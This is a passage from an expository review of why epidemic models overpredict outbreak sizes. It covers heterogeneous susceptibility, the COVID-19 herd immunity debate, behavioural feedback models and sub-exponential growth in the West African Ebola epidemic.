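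Selective depletion has little effect early in an epidemic. If R0 is 2 and 1 per cent of people have caught the disease, Rt is 1.98 when everyone is alike and 1.96 when v = 1. No surveillance system could detect this difference. Forecasters who fit either model to early growth will therefore estimate the same R0, and the two models' forecasts for the next fortnight will be nearly identical.

For the same reason, selective depletion across a whole country cannot explain the overprediction for Liberia in 2014. The country had reported about 2,400 Ebola cases by 9 September, or perhaps 6,000 with the CDC's correction for missed cases, in a population of a little over four million. With v = 1, even 6,000 infections lower Rt by only about 0.3 per cent. Growth stopped within weeks, so something else stopped it. Transmission may have slowed locally as the virus ran out of susceptible contacts in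 particular households and villages.

### Final size and the herd immunity threshold

The effect on the total number of infections is much larger, and a short derivation gives its size. Dividing the SIR model's first equation by its third removes time:

dS/dR = −R0 × S/N

If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the solution is s = e^(−R0 r), where r is the share of people who have recovered. When the epidemic is over, nobody is infectious, so everybody is either recovered or still susceptible. Writing z for the final size, r = z and s = 1 − z, which gives

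z = 1 − e^(−R0 z)

The equation has no simple solution for z, but a computer finds it at once. For R0 = 2, z is about 0.80.

When people differ, someone with relative susceptibility x escapes infection with probability e^(−x R0 z). The share of the population that escapes is the average of this probability over everyone. For a gamma distribution with mean 1, the average is (1 + v R0 z)^(−1/v), so

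z = 1 − (1 + v R0 z)^(−1/v)

As v approaches 0, this becomes the homogeneous formula. When v = 1, it simplifies to z = 1 − 1/R0, so an epidemic with R0 = 2 infects 50 per cent of people, whereas the SIR model predicts 80 per cent.

The herd immunity threshold, the immune share of the population at which Rt reaches 1 and infections begin to decline, falls too. Setting Rt = 1 in the formula for Rt gives a threshold of 1 − R0^(−1/(1+v)). Final size is larger than the threshold because the people who are infectious when Rt reaches 1 go on to infect others. For R0 = 2:

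| v | Final size | Homogeneous forecast ÷ final size | Herd immunity threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone alike) | 80% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.3 | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.2 | 21% |
| 4 | 23% | 3.5 | 13% |

Ignoring even extreme variation in susceptibility inflates the forecast by a factor of only three or four, far less than the factor of 28 for Liberia. Variation also lowers the peak. With R0 = 2, the largest share of people infectious at one time is 15 per cent in the SIR model and 9 per cent with v = 1, a difference that matters a great deal to hospitals.

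The lower thresholds apply only to immunity from infection. Random vaccination does not reach the most susceptible people first, so its threshold is closer to the classic 1 − 1/R0, as Rose and colleagues point out.

The final size depends slightly on the shape of the distribution as well as on v. Novozhilov (2012), in *Epidemiological models with parametric heterogeneity*, compared a gamma distribution with a Wald distribution, which has the same mean and variance but a differently shaped tail. With R0 = 2 and v = 1, the final size is 50 per cent for the gamma distribution and 54 per cent for the Wald. That difference is small compared with the error from ignoring the variation, which gives a final size of 80 per cent.

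### Susceptibility, infectiousness and contacts

In a well-mixed population whose members are equally susceptible, the final size of an epidemic depends only on the average number of people each case infects, not on how much that number varies between cases, as Miller (2019) explains in *Distribution of outbreak sizes for SIR disease in finite populations*. Once thousands of people are infectious, the cases that infect nobody and those that infect twenty average out. Variation matters at the beginning, when chance can still end the outbreak.

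A person who meets many others is more likely to catch the disease and, once infected, to pass it on. Such people tend to be infected early, so those still susceptible would transmit less on average if infected. When contact rates are gamma-distributed, Rt falls in proportion to s^(1+2v), faster than when only susceptibility varies.

The following figures are for R0 = 2 and infectious periods of equal length. Infectiousness varies with dispersion parameter k = 0.1, as in the earlier branching-process example, and susceptibility and contacts vary with v = 1.

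| What varies between people | Chance that one new case starts a large outbreak | Final size if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Infectiousness only | 11% | 80% |
| Susceptibility only | 80% | 50% |
| Contacts | 62% | 38% |

Forecasters should therefore find out why a disease spreads through superspreading events, because the cause affects the size of an outbreak. If some patients simply shed more virus, a large outbreak is less likely to start but no smaller once it has. If superspreaders have unusually many contacts, a large outbreak is both less likely to start and smaller if it does.

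Novozhilov's paper contains an apparent exception, in which variation in infectiousness makes the epidemic larger. In that model, people are as infectious as whoever infected them, as they would be if several strains of a virus were circulating. The more infectious strains then spread fastest, so a forecast that ignored the variation would be too low.

Coffeng and de Vlas (2021), in *Predicting epidemics and the impact of interventions in heterogeneous settings*, simulated variation in contact rates person by person, in populations of 10,000 with a disease resembling COVID-19 (R0 = 2.5). They adjusted transmission so that early growth was the same in each version. When everyone was alike, 90 per cent caught the disease. When contact rates varied modestly, following a gamma distribution with v of about 0.3, 74 per cent did. Dividing people into ten communities, with people of similar contact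 rates clustered together, lowered the figure to 70 per cent.

Geography can have a similar effect, because people in cities tend to have more contacts. *Spatial heterogeneity affects predictions from early-curve fitting of pandemic outbreaks* used Danish population data to test a standard model fitted to early infections. The fitted curve matched the number of infected people very well when contacts did not depend on local population density. When contacts did depend on density, the model greatly overestimated the peak and total number of infected people, even if the differences between places were small.

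### When the homogeneous model predicts too few

Ignoring differences in susceptibility appears to bias epidemic forecasts upward. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed average susceptibility, an epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. The result holds for any distribution of susceptibility. The proof uses the fact that a person's probability of escaping infection, e^(−ax), is a convex function of their susceptibility x, where a is the infection pressure they have faced. If two people start out equally susceptible, lowering one's susceptibility and raising the other's by the same amount therefore increases their average chance of escape.

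For example, if half of a population has a relative susceptibility of 1.5 and half has 0.5, an epidemic with R0 = 2 infects 68 per cent of people, compared with 80 per cent if everyone has the average susceptibility of 1.

But Izyumtseva and colleagues warn that the answer depends on which quantity the modeller matches between the two populations. A modeller could match the average infection pressure that people withstand before they fall ill, instead of average susceptibility. This pressure is proportional to 1/x, so it is 0.67 for the more susceptible half and 2 for the other half, averaging 1.33. The matching homogeneous population has a susceptibility of 1/1.33 = 0.75 and therefore an R0 of 1.5. Its final size is 58 per cent, and the homogeneous model now predicts too few infections.

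Forecasters estimate R0 in different ways, and the theorem applies when they fit early growth. Growth at the start of an epidemic depends on average susceptibility, not on how much susceptibility varies between people, so fitting it matches the average. If people differ only in susceptibility, a forecast that treats everyone as identical will then overestimate the final size of the epidemic.

A forecaster who estimates R0 from other measurements, rather than from early case growth, can get the early forecast wrong. In simulations by Coffeng and de Vlas, a homogeneous population needed a transmission rate of 0.5 per day to produce the early growth, but a population with varying contacts needed an average of only 0.395, because highly connected people drove the early spread. Putting 0.395 into the homogeneous model would give an R0 of about 2 instead of 2.5, so the forecast would be too low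 in the first weeks, when health officials most need it.

Gomes, Blagborough and colleagues argue in *Remodelling selection to optimise disease forecasts and policies* that homogeneous models fitted to early data tend to overpredict cases, but that models with too much variation may underpredict them. For example, if R0 is 2 and the true v is 1, a modeller who assumes v is 4 would predict a final size of 23 per cent, while the actual final size would be 50 per cent.

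### Forecast sizes and measured ones

Rose and colleagues tested their formula on the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. They took 78 published estimates of R0 from its early stages and calculated the final size that each implied for v = 0, 1 and 4. At the median R0 of 1.47, the formula predicts that 56, 32 and 14 per cent of people, respectively, will catch the virus. The predictions that included variation (v = 1 and 4) agreed better with 11 surveys that measured antibodies in people's blood after the outbreak.

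The comparison supports the view that the homogeneous forecast was too high, but it does less to explain why. The R0 estimates and the surveys came from different places, and Rose and colleagues acknowledge that measures such as social distancing would also have reduced the final size. If v makes up for everything the model leaves out, it will appear to measure only heterogeneity when it also reflects these other factors.

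In *Beyond R0*, Hébert-Dufresne, Althouse and colleagues (2020) compared the sizes predicted by the classic final-size formula with the reported sizes of six outbreaks. The predictions in the table use the central estimate of R0 for each outbreak.

| Outbreak | R0 | k | Classic formula | Reported share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, Europe, 1958–73 | 3.19 | 0.37 | 95% | 55% |
| Influenza, Baltimore, 1918 | 1.77 | 0.94 | 72% | 40% |
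| Influenza, Italy, 2009 (school-age children) | 1.32 | 8.1 | 44% | 39% |
| SARS, 2003 | 1.63 | 0.16 | 66% | 0–15% |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 89% | 14–15% |
| MERS, 2013 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0% | 0% |

The classic formula overestimated the size of five of the six outbreaks. The exception was MERS, for which the formula could not predict a large epidemic because R0 was below 1. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues also calculated the sizes with a network model that used k as well as R0, and its results were closer to the reported figures. The classic formula's error was smallest for influenza in Italy, where k was highest, meaning that infections were spread most evenly among cases.

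The evidence from Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues is weakest for COVID-19 and SARS, where the gap is widest. The COVID-19 figures come from a survey in one German municipality and from tests of women giving birth at two hospitals, both early in the pandemic, so they cannot be final sizes. Isolation and quarantine stopped SARS in 2003. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues accept that any method will overestimate an outbreak if it leaves out interventions and changes in behaviour, and they put more weight on smallpox among unvaccinated people and the two influenza outbreaks. Even for these outbreaks, the estimates of R0, k and the share infected did not necessarily come from the same population.

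The network model also assumes that superspreaders have more contacts than other people, which makes them both more likely to catch the disease and more likely to spread it. If k is low instead because some patients shed far more virus than others, Miller's result applies, and k should not change the final size. Counts of how many people each case infected cannot show which explanation is right.

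### Heterogeneity or strong interventions

Modellers could avoid these doubts if they could estimate v from the epidemic itself. Early on, however, s is still close to 1, so every value of v gives nearly the same curve. Later, v affects how the curve bends, but so do lockdowns and cautious behaviour. A population that varies a lot under weak restrictions can produce almost the same case curve as a uniform population under strong ones. Statisticians call parameters unidentified when different combinations of their values produce practically the same data, as happens here.

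Coffeng and de Vlas used their homogeneous model to generate four weekly data points after an intervention that halved transmission, then fitted all three versions of the model to them. The estimated reduction in transmission was 51 per cent with the homogeneous model, 49 per cent with varying contacts and 46 per cent with clustered communities. The uncertainty intervals overlapped almost completely, with lower limits of about 30 or 40 per cent and upper limits of about 60 per cent.

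If the restrictions stayed in place, the three fitted models gave similar forecasts. If the restrictions ended once fewer than 100 people were infectious, the homogeneous model predicted a pronounced second wave, the model with varying contacts a smaller one, and the model with clustered communities none. Coffeng and de Vlas judged that even data on the decline after the first peak would hardly help to choose between the models. In their later *Response to RSS discussion*, they agreed with a critic that short-term predictions are generally less sensitive to the choice of model. The forecasts differ months later, or after a change of policy.

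Mohammed, Robertson and Gomes (2025), in *On the simultaneous inference of susceptibility distributions and intervention effects*, tested the problem more systematically. They simulated 200 sets of daily infections in a population of 100,000, with R0 = 3, v = 2 and restrictions that cut contacts by 70 per cent from day 20. They fitted a homogeneous and a heterogeneous model to the first 100 days. Both fitted reasonably well, but the homogeneous model compensated for the missing variation by overestimating the cut in contacts, at 76 per cent instead of the true 70.

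That difference of six percentage points led to very different forecasts after day 100. The homogeneous model forecast a second wave with a peak of about 2,750 infections a day, nearly four times the first peak. The heterogeneous model forecast a peak between about 300 and 1,000, close to the true peak in the simulation. The homogeneous forecast was too high because the model's estimate of the restrictions' effect included the effect of selective depletion.

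The heterogeneous model recovered the true values on average, so a single epidemic contains some information about v. But its estimates of heterogeneity and of the contacts that remained under restrictions had a correlation of 0.974. When it overestimated variation, it almost always underestimated the strength of the restrictions, and vice versa. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because Mohammed and colleagues fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data and used complete counts of infections, whereas real forecasters have to work with reported cases or deaths.

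They solved this by fitting two epidemics together. The second had the same parameters but started with ten times as many infected people, so the restrictions began at a later stage of that epidemic. Selective depletion had gone further by then, while the effect of the restrictions was the same, so the model could separate the two. The confidence interval narrowed by 93 per cent for the coefficient of variation and by 86 per cent for the strength of restrictions.

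The method requires two populations that share the same parameters. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Simultaneous Inference of Susceptibility Distributions and Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions*, Mohammed (2026) also found that fitting two epidemics with the wrong distribution of susceptibility can give a precise but wrong estimate. However, using the wrong distribution generally harmed forecasts less than ignoring variation in susceptibility.

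### The COVID-19 herd immunity dispute

The problem became a public controversy in 2020. Early COVID-19 models projected that an unmitigated first wave would infect around 90 per cent of people. Several groups replied that variation between people could greatly reduce the epidemic's final size and the herd immunity threshold. Some fits to deaths in England and Scotland put the threshold near 30 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent in a homogeneous model. If the lower figure was right, many places were much closer to the end of their epidemics than official models projected. According to Mohammed and colleagues, government advisers were cautious about the models that included variation because of doubts that their parameters could be identified.

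Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2020), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, agreed that heterogeneity had slowed the first wave but argued that this was not herd immunity. They wrote Rt = R0 × s^λ, where λ is the "immunity factor". In a population where only susceptibility varies, λ equals 1 + v. From hospital and death data for New York City and Chicago, and from estimates for American states, they put λ between 4 and 5. But they argued that much of the variation that produced this value was temporary. Someone who goes to several parties this week may stay at home next month, when someone else will be going to parties instead.

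Selective depletion lasts only as long as the differences between people do. When contacts change, people who escaped infection because they had met few others may start meeting many. Tkachenko and colleagues estimated that the lasting differences gave a λ of only about 2. With R0 = 3, the herd immunity threshold is 20 to 24 per cent for a λ of 4 to 5, 42 per cent for a λ of 2, and 67 per cent if everyone has the same susceptibility and contact rate.

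They thought New York had probably reached a state they called "transient collective immunity". Using data up to the end of May 2020, they predicted virtually no second wave in the city in the immediate future, even if all restrictions ended, but thought later waves could follow as behaviour changed with the seasons. New York had a quiet summer, then a large second wave in the winter of 2020–21. England also had a large winter wave.

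These waves are evidence against any claim that the first wave had already brought lasting herd immunity, but they do not show that heterogeneity was unimportant. Even with a threshold of 30 per cent, a second wave could occur wherever the first had infected fewer people than that. New variants also raised the threshold by spreading more easily. With λ = 2, an increase in R0 from 3 to 4.5 raises the threshold from 42 to 53 per cent. The quiet summer is also a weak test, because New York kept some of its restrictions.

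Gomes and colleagues reply that the important differences are long-lasting. In their view, variation in risk comes mainly from social and economic disadvantage, which doesn't reverse during a pandemic. They also point out that fits to COVID-19 deaths in England and Scotland gave similar coefficients of variation whether the data covered one wave or two.

The reply answers only part of the objection. Poor people can remain at higher risk than rich people for years while each person's contacts still vary from week to week. One contact survey recorded the same people on a weekday and on a weekend day. The coefficient of variation was about 1.4 to 1.6 for single days but 1.1 for the average of the two, so v, the square of this coefficient, fell by roughly half. Some of the variation persists, but a single-day survey will overstate how much.

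The estimate of λ from American cities may be too high, because places with severe first waves probably also had the most frightened residents. If people in New York cut their contacts more than the model allowed for, the extra fall in Rt would look like immunity and inflate the estimate.

The evidence from England and Scotland is also less firm than the agreement between results from one wave and two suggests. Mohammed's thesis fitted a joint model to first-wave deaths in both countries, but two epidemics were too few to determine the amount of heterogeneity. The estimate still depended on how the model represented restrictions, the assumed delay between infection and death, and the statistical assumptions made before fitting.

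## Transmission that slows during an outbreak

Transmission often slows long before selective depletion has much effect, as it did in Liberia in 2014. The SIR model cannot reproduce this because its transmission rate β is constant, so a forecaster who fits it to the first weeks of an outbreak will predict that the early growth will continue for months. Transmission slows for at least three reasons: people protect themselves, the official response grows, and few susceptible people remain in the households and local networks the disease has reached.

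### Three causes of slowing

People who hear of deaths nearby often stay at home, wear masks or avoid the sick, then relax when the danger seems to have passed. A model with constant β ignores these changes. If it is fitted to data that end before people react, it projects the early growth forward as if behaviour will stay the same. If the data include the reaction, the estimate of β falls somewhere between its values before and after people became cautious.

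Governments and aid agencies respond more gradually, as they open treatment units, train contact tracers or close schools. Even slow progress can make a long forecast far too high. In the CDC's model of the West African epidemic, a patient who was not isolated infected 1.8 people and an isolated one about 0.15, so Rt was 1.5 with 18 per cent of patients isolated. If health workers raised that share by five percentage points a week, Rt would reach 1 after about six weeks and 0.5 after twelve. With a generation interval of 9.3 days, a forecaster who held Rt at 1.5 would predict 2.3 times the true daily cases after six weeks and nearly 60 times after twelve.

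Transmission can also slow because the disease runs out of susceptible people locally, even while nearly everyone in the country is still susceptible. If the first patient in a household of six infects two of the other five, each of the three people left then lives with two infectious patients. If the risk from each patient is unchanged, those two patients infect an average of 1.9 people between them, or slightly under one each. Transmission per case has halved in a single generation, although everyone in the household was equally susceptible. A constant-transmission model misses this because it assumes that every patient mixes with the whole population, where the susceptible share S/N is still close to 1.

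Slowing transmission contributes most to overprediction for diseases that spread through close contact. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) reports that family and extended family accounted for more than 70 per cent of Ebola transmission, both in a detailed simulation of Liberia and in the chains of infection that investigators traced. Most patients spent four or five days at home before going to hospital. Influenza travels through the air and reaches many people outside the household, so its early growth is closer to exponential.

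*Formulating human risk response in epidemic models* (2024), a review of 37 papers, describes two ways to model this slowing. In an exogenous model, the modeller sets different parameter values for different periods, such as a lower β during a lockdown. In an endogenous model, the equations include how people's behaviour changes as the disease spreads. Exogenous models can describe a past epidemic well, but forecasting with one also requires predicting when the next lockdown will start and end.

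### Transmission that falls with recent deaths

A simple endogenous model keeps the SIR equations and replaces the constant β with

β(t) = β0 × e^(−ζd)

where β0 is the transmission rate before anyone reacts, d is the current number of deaths per day, and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly people react to them. If ζ is 0.05, ten deaths a day reduce transmission to 61 per cent of its original rate and 50 deaths a day reduce it to 8 per cent. As deaths fall, transmission recovers.

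The effective reproduction number becomes Rt = R0 × s × e^(−ζd), where s is the susceptible share and d is the number of deaths a day. Early in an epidemic s is close to 1, so growth stops when d reaches ln R0 / ζ. With R0 = 2.5 and ζ = 0.05, that is about 18 deaths a day. In a city of a million people where the disease kills one per cent of those infected, this means about 1,800 infections a day. Deaths then decline slowly as immunity builds up. If nobody reacted and people stayed infectious for ten days, the SIR model predicts that 23 per cent of the city would be infectious at the peak, with roughly 230 deaths a day.

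The two epidemics look almost identical at the start because, at one death a day, people's reaction has cut transmission by only 5 per cent. Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz (2018), in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, compared a simple SIR model with versions in which people reduce their contacts as current or cumulative cases rise. The epidemics with behaviour change initially spread at nearly the same speed as those without it, but ended with far fewer cases.

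In the constant model, by contrast, the early growth rate determines R0 (for a given infectious period) and therefore the final size. To see what happens when β varies, divide the model's first equation by S and add it up over the whole epidemic:

ln(1 − z) = −(1/N) × ∫ β(t) I dt

Here z is the final size, as a share of the population. Everyone who catches the disease eventually recovers (or dies, which the simple model counts as recovery), so γ∫I dt = zN. Substituting this gives

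z = 1 − e^(−R̄z)

R̄ is the average of β(t)/γ over the epidemic, weighted by the number of people infectious at each moment. Replacing R0 with R̄ in the standard final-size formula gives the total share of people infected. Since β(t) never exceeds β0, R̄ cannot exceed R0, and any reaction that lowers transmission makes the epidemic smaller. If R0 is 2 but R̄ is 1.3, the epidemic infects 42 per cent of people instead of 80. R̄ cannot be measured from early growth because it depends on how people will behave later.

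Updating the forecast with new data does not necessarily solve the problem. Eksin and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which corrects a model's current state after each new observation. In simulated outbreaks with behaviour change, the simple SIR model still forecast poorly after repeated corrections, while the model that included behaviour change overcame its initial errors. Correcting the number of infected people helps little if the equations leave out the behaviour change that will soon slow transmission.

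### R0 too low, final size too high

Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, looked for this bias in COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. They fitted a constant-transmission model and three feedback models, which used the exponential formula above, the slower-acting β0/(1 + ζd), and a combination of the two. Their preprint with the same title (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2025) covered 30 locations, and the feedback models fitted better in at least 28. The final paper applied stricter rules on data quality and kept 20 locations, and the feedback models fitted better in at least 18.

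The constant model gave a lower R0 than the combined feedback model in all 20 places, by a median of 1.26 (range 0.15 to 2.67). It still gave a larger final size in every place, by a median of 2.96 percentage points, or about 30,000 extra infections per million people. In Wisconsin the difference was 7.87 points.

A model that assumes constant transmission can underestimate how contagious a disease is and still overpredict how many people it will infect. When fitted to a whole wave, it gives an estimate between R̄ and the true R0. Suppose R0 is 2.5 and R̄ is 1.5, so that the epidemic infects 58 per cent of people. A constant model with a fitted value of 1.8 would predict a final size of 73 per cent.

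Pant and colleagues prove that if both models have the same R0, the constant model's epidemic is at least as large as the feedback model's. This does not establish their claim that the double bias is an inevitable mathematical consequence of ignoring behaviour, because the constant model had the lower R0 in their fits. In the example above, a constant model with an R0 of 1.3 would predict that 42 per cent of people are infected, which is too few. The evidence for the double bias comes from the 20 fits and from simulations, in which they generated deaths from a feedback model with parameters chosen to resemble Massachusetts, then fitted the constant model to them. The constant model underestimated R0 and overestimated final size, and both errors grew as ζ increased.

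The feedback models' better fit is weaker evidence, because they have an extra parameter and include the constant model as the special case ζ = 0. The data from New York and Iowa favoured the constant model. New Yorkers changed their behaviour a great deal in spring 2020, but deaths there rose and fell almost symmetrically, without the long tail that the feedback models produce.

The gap of three points probably understates the constant model's error, because the three feedback models probably overestimated infections too. In all three, transmission returns to β0 as deaths fall to zero, so the modelled epidemic cannot end until immunity alone keeps Rt below 1. At least 1 − 1/R0 of the population must therefore be infected, which is two thirds if R0 is 3. The early COVID-19 surveys described in the previous section found that 14 or 15 per cent of people had caught the virus. Pant and colleagues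 also excluded places where deaths levelled off after the peak, although strong feedback tends to produce such a plateau.

### Generalised growth

Forecasters often lack the data to say why an outbreak is slowing. They can still allow for it with the generalised-growth model, which Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, write as

dC/dt = r × C^p

where C is the cumulative count and p, between 0 and 1, is the "deceleration of growth" parameter. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p = 0, the number of new cases per day is constant and the cumulative count rises in a straight line. Values in between give sub-exponential growth. For p below 1, the solution is

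C(t) = [r(1 − p)t + C(0)^(1−p)]^(1/(1−p))

An outbreak with 100 cases that is growing by about 3.5% a day has about 3.5 new cases a day at first. If that percentage rate lasted, the count would double every 20 days. To keep this starting point the same, r must be 0.035 for p = 1 and 0.35 for p = 0.5.

| p | Cases after 28 days | Cases after 120 days | Exponential forecast ÷ cases at 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
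| 1 | 264 | 6,400 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 252 | 3,240 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 243 | 2,060 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 227 | 1,160 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 221 | 950 | 6.7 |

After four weeks, the exponential forecast is only 20 per cent above the curve with p = 0.5, but after 120 days it is nearly seven times as high. With p = 0.5, the doubling time keeps lengthening, and the last doubling before day 120 takes 52 days.

Even a p slightly below 1 matters when a disease spreads fast. Chowell and Viboud simulated outbreaks with r = 0.4 per day, p = 0.96 and a five-day generation interval. They fitted an exponential curve to the first three generations and used it to forecast the next three, but the forecasts quickly ran too high. The formula gives a rough estimate of the error. An outbreak that starts with one case reaches about 220 cases on day 15 and 18,000 on day 30, while an exponential curve through the day 0 and day 15 values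 reaches 47,000 on day 30, 2.6 times as many.

### Ebola in the districts of West Africa

The best-known evidence for sub-exponential growth comes from Ebola. In *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015) examined weekly case reports for 2014 from districts of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone that had counted at least 100 cases. The national totals grew roughly exponentially for periods, but linear or quadratic growth fitted the district data better than exponential growth over three or more generations of infection. Quadratic growth corresponds to p = 0.5.

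Chowell and Viboud later estimated that p averaged about 0.6 across the districts. It was close to 1 in Margibi in Liberia and in Bombali and Bo in Sierra Leone, but near 0.1 in Bomi in Liberia and Kenema in Sierra Leone. For comparison, p was above 0.85 for influenza in San Francisco in 1918 and for a smallpox outbreak in Bangladesh in 1972.

If infection spread only between neighbours, one would expect the number of people infected to grow with the square of time. Chowell and colleagues describe a grid in which each person has four contacts. The disease advances across the grid as a wave, so the number infected grows like the area of an expanding patch. Most people behind the wave front have already had the disease, and only patients at the edge can infect anyone new.

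National counts grew faster because the virus kept reaching new districts, on average one every 10 to 13 days in each country. If new outbreaks begin at a steady rate and each grows with the square of time, their total grows with the cube. The total would grow exponentially only if outbreaks started at an ever faster rate, which cannot continue because a country has a limited number of districts. A national curve can therefore look exponential for months and then slow abruptly.

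In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already sub-exponential before health agencies intervened. WHO did not hear of the outbreak until 23 March 2014. A growing official response therefore cannot explain this early slowing, but clustered contacts or people's own caution could. Chowell and colleagues thought the network of contacts was the more plausible cause at that stage, but they did not fit transmission models that could test this. Late reporting may also have distorted some of the case curves, though they doubt that it explains the pattern in all 22 districts.

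Few forecasters could have used this pattern in time, because the public data were national totals until November 2014. By the time WHO released district counts, the main surge had passed. Chowell and colleagues recommended limiting forecasts that assume exponential growth to the next two to four generations of Ebola, or one to two months. In the review of West African forecasts described earlier, including damped growth in a forecast was associated with a 90 per cent lower error.

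### Television viewing and influenza in Mexico

Damping describes a slowdown in transmission without measuring its cause. Springborn, Chowell and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for behavioral responses during a flu epidemic using home television viewing*, tried to measure people's caution during the H1N1 influenza outbreak in central Mexico. They reasoned that people who watch more television are spending more time at home. The government closed schools in metropolitan Mexico City on 24 April 2009, and pupils returned on 11 May. Viewing rose about 20 per cent above normal in the first week of closure, then drifted back to normal before the closure ended. Over the whole period, the average increase was 24 per cent for children and 9 per cent for adults.

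Springborn and colleagues fitted three models to 41 days of confirmed cases. One held transmission constant, one let it drop once during the closure, and one varied it daily with television viewing. The constant model's estimate of the baseline transmission rate was 12 per cent lower than the other two models' estimates. All three models gave similar estimates until 24 April. After that, the constant model's estimate fell with each added day of data, while the others stayed nearly level. Pant and colleagues found the same bias in the COVID-19 data.

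In four-day-ahead forecasts, the model with constant transmission consistently predicted too many cases once the closure began. The model with a single step, which cut transmission by 36 per cent, did better than the one based on daily television viewing. Viewing returned to normal in early May, so the viewing model predicted that transmission would recover, but cases fell. People may have been washing their hands or wearing masks, or watching less television while still at home. By the end of the closure, all three models were predicting too many cases.

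The step model also had the advantage of forecasting only four days ahead, so it was reasonable to assume that closed schools would stay closed. A two-month forecast would require guessing when they will reopen.

### Behavioural models of COVID-19

Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared three ways of representing behaviour during the first COVID-19 wave in eight cities and in Gauteng, a South African province. The first model used Google's data on people's movements. The second moved susceptible people into a cautious group as reported deaths rose, and later let them gradually return. The third reduced transmission directly as recent and cumulative deaths rose. Gozzi and colleagues repeatedly fitted each model to the weekly deaths so far and forecast the next four weeks.

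Each model's weighted interval score (lower is better) was compared with the score of a baseline that predicts no change from the latest weekly count.

| Model | Median score ÷ baseline's | Share of forecasts better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Movement data | 0.67 | 60% |
| Direct response to deaths | 0.83 | 58% |

All three also beat a generalised logistic curve, which combines the parameter p with a ceiling on cases. The model with a cautious group did at least as well overall as the one that used movement data. It needed no data on behaviour, which makes it useful in countries where such data are poor or missing. It also didn't have to assume, as the movement model did, that people would keep moving about as they had in the last week of data.

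The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because Gozzi and colleagues used death counts that included later corrections. A good forecast also doesn't show that a model has the right mechanism. For Santiago de Chile, the estimated R0 was 4.20 with the movement model and 1.87 and 1.77 with the other two. None of the models separates voluntary caution from obedience to official rules, so they can't be used to determine which of the two slowed transmission.

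Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested feedback on much longer horizons. They started with 490,210 forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths, which 61 models had made up to 20 weeks ahead between April 2020 and March 2021. The forecasts covered the United States as a whole and its states and territories. Statistical models did better than most transmission models in the first few weeks, and transmission models did better beyond four or five weeks.

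They then built a small model of their own, called SEIRb, in which

β = β0 × w / (1 + αf)^γ

Here w is the effect of the weather, f is the death rate per person as people perceive it after a delay, and α and γ (which is not the recovery rate here) set how strongly they react. People in the model can become cautious at one speed and relax at another, so it can produce repeated waves in which deaths make people careful, falling deaths make them careless, and infections rise again.

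SEIRb outperformed the median of all the models, an ensemble that is hard to beat, and ranked second among individual models for horizons beyond five weeks. In the clearest test of feedback, Rahmandad and colleagues removed it from SEIRb and changed nothing else. The model then did worse than both the median and most individual models. However, the researchers measured absolute error, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from correcting forecasts that were too high.

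The researchers built SEIRb after the events it forecast, so hindsight may have helped them, although they fitted it only to data available before each forecast date. The test period also ended before vaccination and the Delta variant changed the course of deaths.

Feedback may also explain why the crude forecast of no change does so well. When Rt is well above 1, deaths rise until people become more careful, and when it is well below 1, people relax. Both responses push Rt towards 1, where the number of new cases stays constant. Among the existing models, the US-based Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation produced some of the best long-range forecasts. Its main scenario assumed that officials would impose restrictions in a place once projected deaths there passed eight per million people per day.

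### Where damping overcorrects

A forecaster who assumes p = 0.5 when growth is really exponential will predict 950 cases where 6,400 occur. The risk of predicting too few cases is greatest when a slowdown is temporary. During the 2026 Ebola epidemic in Congo, curves with a ceiling fitted to a summer slowdown implied that the epidemic was nearing its end, but the count soon passed their upper limits. Generalised growth curves have no ceiling, so the error is milder. With any p above 0, they predict that daily cases will keep rising.

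A term that makes transmission decay steadily with time ends every epidemic, whatever people do, and can never produce a second wave. Models with feedback can produce one only if they let caution fade. In the third model that Gozzi and colleagues tested, part of the reduction in transmission depended on cumulative deaths, which never fall, so transmission could never fully recover. That model did significantly worse than the no-change baseline in Rio de Janeiro, and this assumption may be part of the reason.

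Data on behaviour can mislead forecasters in the same direction. People in Bogotá began to move about much less in March 2020, when countries around the world were taking emergency measures. The movement model estimated that Rt was below 1 in March or April, but cases and deaths continued to rise. The model also forecast worse than the baseline there.

People's reactions change over time too. LeJeune, Childs and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) report in a conference abstract that Americans and others cut their movements less in later COVID-19 waves, even though death rates remained high. They suggest that people were tired, short of money or better informed, and had turned to cheaper precautions such as masks. A model with ζ fitted to the first wave would then overestimate the reaction in the third, and predict too few cases unless masks made up the difference.

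A value of p from one district describes how the virus runs out of contacts in that district. If a forecaster applies it to a national total while the virus is still reaching new districts, the forecast will be too low.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

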